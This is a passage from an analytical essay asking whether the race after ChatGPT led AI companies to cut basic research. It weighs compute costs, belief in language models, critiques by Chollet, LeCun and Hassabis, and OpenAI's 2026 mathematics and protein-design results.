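Only the AlphaFold case gives much support to the idea that companies moved researchers because the researchers had finished their work. Even there, the idea explains the moves to fusion and enzyme design better than it explains Jumper's transfer to the coding team. At FAIR, nobody claimed that the work on proteins or drug therapies was complete.

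### The rising cost of compute

Large language models became so expensive to train that even a company without competitors might have merged its teams and closed smaller projects. Hassabis has said that Google didn't have enough chips for two attempts at a leading model. If cost was the main reason for the changes, projects that need many chips should have suffered most, and cheaper research should have survived. The end of Sora fits that pattern, as does the survival of quantum computing at Google and glass data storage at Microsoft.

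But competition is partly responsible for the cost. A company with no rivals could wait two years and train the same model on cheaper and faster chips. Google couldn't wait while OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing new models every few months, and all of them were bidding for the same hardware and electricity. Even if a manager truthfully says that a project ended for lack of chips, there might have been enough for it if the companies had been developing models more slowly.

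### Belief in language models

Many executives and researchers sincerely came to think that language models were the best route to their long-term goals. Jakub Pachocki has argued this at length, and former employees said that Mark Zuckerberg became convinced of it too. On this explanation, a company that moves people to Gemini or Muse is still pursuing long-horizon research, but has concluded that one line of it will achieve more than the others. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that this was at least a reasonable bet.

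University researchers also changed direction, though they had no search business to defend. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* counts 14,805 AI preprints in 2022, 21,847 in 2023 and 44,832 in 2025, most of them academic. The count covers all of AI, and language models may have helped people write papers faster, but a tripling in three years suggests that the excitement spread well beyond a few threatened companies. Some researchers at those companies probably changed direction voluntarily.

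Google's behaviour before ChatGPT is the best evidence that belief in the technology wasn't enough to cause the shift. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, but it kept LaMDA from the public and left Brain and DeepMind separate. ChatGPT's launch changed Google's competitive position and its managers' beliefs about the market on the same day, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

OpenAI offers a partial test of whether companies neglect slow work only because they are trying to catch up, since it was ahead for much of 2023 and early 2024. It backed reasoning models but repeatedly refused chips to the Superalignment team, whose research was further from any product. OpenAI's leaders may have believed more strongly in other work, or they may have been as worried about losing first place as Google was about regaining it.

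### Evidence that would separate the causes

ChatGPT may not account for any definite percentage of the change, because the causes may have worked together. Suppose Alphabet closed Everyday Robots only because budget cuts and the AI race came at the same time, and would have kept it if it had faced only one of them. Removing either cause would then have prevented the closure, so the whole closure could be attributed to either one.

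This problem arises in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models three AI companies racing through the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months when the companies race and would last 69 months under a common rule on research. The companies hurry partly because each wants the commercial prize and partly because each bears only some of the risk it creates. In Gan's main case, removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe between racing and the common rule. Averaging over both orders of removal lowers the contest's share to 65%.

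Gan also assumes how fast the companies race and sets the strength of the contest to match. Discounting and shared risk explain only a little of that speed, so he attributes the rest to the contest. A historian of these companies could easily do the same with ChatGPT, crediting it with every change that layoffs and finished projects can't explain. For example, Strauss and colleagues suggest that DeepMind's research figures probably reflect its shift from a pure research laboratory to the home of Gemini. That is likely, but they don't test it against Google's rules on publishing, which could lower the number of papers without any change in the research.

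Four kinds of evidence would do more to settle the question, and the companies hold most of it.

- Plans from before 30 November 2022 would show what the companies already intended. If Google had drafted a merger of Brain and DeepMind that summer, ChatGPT only brought it forward.
- Yearly figures for compute by project, in both absolute amounts and shares, would show whether exploratory teams lost chips or just grew more slowly than the language-model teams.
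- Records of rejected proposals would be useful if managers wrote down their reasons at the time. "Too expensive", "unlikely to work" and "Anthropic will get there first" point to different causes, though a manager may give the most respectable one.
- Later decisions would show which changes lasted. Work that a company dropped to save money could return when money is plentiful, and work it dropped to catch up could return when it is ahead. Work that its leaders no longer believe in would probably stay closed in both cases.

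Researchers could then compare companies that ChatGPT threatened to different degrees. Suppose exploratory work fell from 40% to 20% of compute at the more threatened companies and from 40% to 30% at the less threatened ones. The shared fall of 10 points might come from costs or changed beliefs, and the extra 10 points would be a first estimate of the threat's effect.

It is hard to find a company for the second group, because any laboratory large enough to compare with Google's was probably competing too. Microsoft's search engine had little to lose to ChatGPT, but Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer and was already rushing to release OpenAI's models before the public had heard of ChatGPT. Universities had no products to protect from ChatGPT, but they could not afford the same experiments and lost researchers to companies that had them.

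## Has basic research suffered?

Basic research seeks new knowledge without a particular use in mind. Competition could have moved many researchers to language models without harming basic research, if they discovered as much there as they would have in their old jobs. Basic research would have suffered if science is now advancing more slowly, if there are fewer other methods to try if language models stop improving, or if outsiders learn less of what companies discover. Any one of these could be true without the others, though critics of the shift often treat them as one claim.

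### Chollet on OpenAI

François Chollet, then at Google and the creator of Keras, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, made the broadest accusation. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024, he said OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "probably like 5-10 years" (transcript excerpted on the blog New Savanna, 2024). Chollet said researchers had shared all the best results openly four years earlier, but OpenAI had then caused a "complete closing down of frontier research publishing". He said OpenAI had also set off so much excitement that "LLMs have sucked the oxygen out of the room", and he considered LLMs an off-ramp on the path to AGI.

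He is right that companies became less open about their research, but his complaint is overstated. Google itself chose to limit what it published, even if OpenAI's success prompted that choice, and in January 2025 DeepSeek described its methods in enough detail for Meta to use some of them in Llama 4.

The estimate of five to ten years is harder to accept. If AGI arrives in 2030, a delay that long means researchers would have reached it between 2020 and 2025 without OpenAI, which few people would believe. The estimate makes sense only if AGI is still a long way off and LLMs do not lead to it.

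Chollet had a test for this in ARC, a set of visual puzzles he designed in which the solver has to work out a new rule from a few examples. According to *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, he thought the question was empirical, but doubted that LLMs alone would solve ARC and believed that existing methods had plateaued. Six months later he reported that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on it. Since o3 had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, Chollet could fairly reply that it was more than a larger version of the models he had criticised. But o3 came from a company he thought was holding the field back, and progress has not levelled off since.

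His remark about oxygen fits better with accounts from people inside the companies. Ten current and former OpenAI employees said much the same about chips for work outside language models.

### LeCun on language models

Yann LeCun's objections are more technical. One that he has often made in lectures starts from the way an LLM writes, adding one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose that at each step there is a chance e of a mistake that ruins the answer. The chance that an answer of n tokens is right is then

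(1 − e)^n

If e, the chance of error at each token, is 0.1%, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 90% of the time, one of 1,000 tokens about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 tries. On this argument, long chains of reasoning are hopeless unless the model almost never errs.

The formula assumes that the model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models can, because they check their work, abandon an approach that fails and try another. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result in the company's October 2026 release took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful subscription service. A model that could not correct itself would have had little chance of finding a valid proof in that time.

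To compare a child with a chatbot, LeCun also estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. That comes to about 115 trillion bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train the largest LLMs. The child has also learned how objects fall, roll and break, which people rarely write down. LeCun's basic point is reasonable, though counting bytes exaggerates the child's advantage because what a child sees changes little from one moment to the next.

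The mathematical results are strong evidence against the claim that LLMs can't reason or plan, but they are barely relevant to this second argument, because mathematics is written in symbols and a model can practise it without seeing anything. They are not evidence that an LLM would be a good basis for a household robot, or that it learns as efficiently as a child. LeCun was still calling LLMs a dead end in July 2026, a month before OpenAI began training the model behind its largest mathematical results. That prediction already looks wrong about reasoning, but it could still prove right about machines that act in the physical world.

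### Hassabis on leaving AI in the laboratory

Demis Hassabis has said that, if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer while DeepMind did more things like AlphaFold and maybe cured cancer. The online interview series Huge Conversations introduced him as having sold DeepMind to Google specifically because Google promised to let it focus on scientific research.

Hassabis knew better than almost anyone what DeepMind could have attempted, and he was implicitly criticising a race his own employer was part of. But the idea that cancer might have been cured by now is also flattering to the head of a laboratory. Such a cure was never likely, because cancer is many diseases and drugs spend years in clinical trials that no model can skip, though Hassabis allowed for this by saying "maybe".

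Hassabis was also treating two separate decisions as one. Google could have kept its chatbots private and still neglected biology, or released them and paid for another AlphaFold, which would have cost little compared with Gemini. His remark is best understood as a claim that the people who would have chosen the next grand challenge, including him, spent those years focused on Gemini.

### Science from general models

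The companies' best defence is that the models they built instead now do basic science. OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August 2026. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by 21 September the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems across most areas of mathematics.

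In the release of 6 October, the model made progress on 372 of the unsolved mathematics problems OpenAI had given it, or roughly one in eleven. OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a single sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The loss is small, but it shows how a mistake can spread when a model quickly builds one result on another.

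Biology is a harder test than mathematics, because scientists have to check the answers in a laboratory. On 24 November, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design proteins using reasoning and code. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) reports that 35 of the 322 designs tested, or 10.9%, showed signs of binding, including at least one for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported 19%, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments.

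A second experiment went better. The models redesigned the target-binding parts of six small antibodies called nanobodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions still showed binding. This task was easier because the starting proteins already worked. On a computer-based test of designing proteins around a required feature, OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

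These results weaken the case for keeping a separate team for every scientific problem. A model trained mainly to reason and write code came close to matching a specialised tool, and may soon surpass it. But the first experiment needed specialised models to supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which designs to test. The general model relied on the kind of research that Meta stopped doing when it dismissed its protein team. If every company had stopped such research several years earlier, OpenAI would have had fewer specialised tools to use.

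### Answers and understanding

Many mathematicians doubt that the number of solved problems measures progress. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, declared that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark was damaging their subject. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, according to Howlett in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. The declaration, which Terence Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

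Famous problems used to be useful landmarks because solving one almost always took new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof, until a student could learn it from a textbook. If a machine produces the proof and nobody discusses or simplifies it, mathematicians learn little beyond the fact that the statement is true. The medallists also complained that companies rushed to announce results without properly writing them up or citing the work they drew on. Akshay Venkatesh, another Fields medallist, had warned in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians risked losing direct experience of understanding.

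More than 7,200 people had signed the letter by 16 September, but Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, had not. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but objected to treating understanding as everyone's main goal. He wrote that some mathematicians mostly want to solve problems and see understanding as the means, and he did not want to tell them, or himself, that their temperament was wrong.

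Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains sharper replies. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and thinks they can interpret a machine's proofs as they do one another's. His employer has an interest in the answer, but he is right that mathematicians use theorems this way. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, accepts that understanding matters most but asks why universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish. In *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, suggests remedying this by giving academics credit for a "motivated explanation", much as they get credit for proving something new.

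The medallists' objection also applies to AlphaFold, which predicts the shape of a protein without explaining how the chain folds into it. Biologists still found the predictions extremely useful, because they can test a shape in an experiment and use it to design a drug. A bare answer is usually less useful in pure mathematics, but a proof contains its reasons, so people can study it later in a way they can't study a prediction. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion". OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding the results.

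The medallists think that companies are doing a great deal of basic research, too fast and for the wrong reasons, so their criticism does not support the complaint that companies neglect it. But their argument does mean that 372 problems solved or advanced by a machine may add less to mathematics than the same number would have if people had spent years on them. Even if they add much less, it is hard to argue that mathematics is moving more slowly than it would have without the competition. There is much less evidence for biology.

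### Alternatives if language models stall

Success with language models can't show that research on other methods is unnecessary, because those methods may be needed if language models fall short later. In the 1990s and 2000s, most AI researchers preferred other methods to neural networks, but LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a few others kept working on them. When faster chips and larger collections of data made neural networks practical, some people already knew how to build them.

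The harm from neglecting alternatives to language models depends on how long those alternatives take to mature. If a rival method needs ten years of work and language models stall in 2030, a laboratory that started on it in 2023 would have three years left, while one that waited for the stall would have all ten.

Gowers's group in Cambridge works on getting computers to prove interesting theorems by first understanding how people do it. No manager closed down this alternative approach, but LLMs can now prove such theorems without those insights, and Gowers writes that "one of the main motivations for our work has disappeared". He compares this to the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. Gowers still thinks the work is valuable, and it might supply some of the understanding that the medallists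 want, but it will probably be harder to persuade students and funders to support it.

His experience is only one case, but it shows that companies aren't to blame for every idea that researchers drop. The Cambridge group had no product to defend. Its approach lost much of its purpose because a competing method worked, which is normal in science. It is more worrying when a company drops an approach before anyone has properly tested it, as Jerry Tworek believed OpenAI was doing with continual learning.

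If LLMs disappoint, the field still has alternatives, and AMI and Ineffable have plenty of money to pursue two of them.

OpenAI's plan to build an automated AI researcher might answer this worry. If the plan succeeds, the system could test neglected methods far more cheaply than people can and quickly make up for lost years. The mathematical results make this more believable than it was in 2024. But the plan works only if language models become good researchers before their progress stalls. If progress stalls first, OpenAI will need alternatives to language models but won't have an automated researcher to develop them.

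### Knowledge shared with outsiders

The evidence is most direct for reduced sharing, because people at DeepMind and Meta have described new limits on publishing. Outsiders mainly lose knowledge about how the best models work.

OpenAI's October release is an example of what a company now shares and what it keeps. Besides the manuscripts, OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing used and figures on how many problems it had tried. It did not release the model, though it said it was working to do so responsibly. The headline complaint in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* is that the model is closed.

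Mathematicians can use OpenAI's theorems without knowing how the model found them, but computer scientists at universities learn little from the 722 proofs about why the model reasons so well or whether a cheaper one could do the same. Google had done nearly the opposite with the transformer, publishing the design that others needed to build their own models.

Keeping training methods secret also makes the evidence on the other possible losses harder to judge. Outsiders can check a proof in Lean, but without the training method they can't tell how much of the model's ability came from new ideas and how much from more chips. If it came mostly from chips, continued progress depends on whether companies can keep buying more, but if it came from ideas, the companies must still be doing a good deal of fundamental research that nobody else can see.

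### Research that never began

Everyone in this debate is comparing what happened with what might have happened. Chollet imagines a field that had kept publishing and exploring, while Hassabis imagines several more breakthroughs like AlphaFold. The companies' defenders have to assume that the mathematical results of 2026 would have come later, or not at all, if researchers had stayed with their earlier work.

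Research that was never proposed is harder to trace than research that was cancelled. Meta's protein team had published its predictions before it was dismissed, so biologists know roughly what they lost. But a scientist who knows that her managers want work on Gemini may never write up her idea about something else, leaving no rejected proposal for a historian to find. A student may choose language models in the first week of a doctorate and never have such an idea.

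The loss is also harder to see because research projects can take years to produce results. AlphaFold 2 came about four years after DeepMind began working on protein folding. If a company did not start a similar project in 2023, the main result would have been due around 2027, so its absence would not yet be noticeable at the end of 2026.

People also tend to judge long-horizon research by its successes. AlphaFold and the transformer are famous because they worked, but most speculative projects produce little. Suppose that companies abandoned 20 projects that each had a 5% chance of a major breakthrough. On average, those projects would have produced one breakthrough, but the chance that all 20 would have failed is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so even someone with a complete list of them couldn't tell whether science had lost anything.

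Without ChatGPT, Google might have kept more of its scientists on proteins, but it would hardly have spent so much on AI. That spending also pays for the chips that run the general models now used in science. A fair comparison has to assume more scientists in basic research but without those chips, and nobody has a good way to estimate how many advances like AlphaFold a smaller, less competitive industry would have produced.

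LeCun's company, AMI, partly shows what research big tech might otherwise have done, because it is pursuing the programme he had announced as FAIR's new beginning. If AMI succeeds, Meta probably gave up something valuable. Failure would be less informative, because AMI has far fewer chips than Meta could have given it, and an idea can be worth trying even if it turns out to be wrong.
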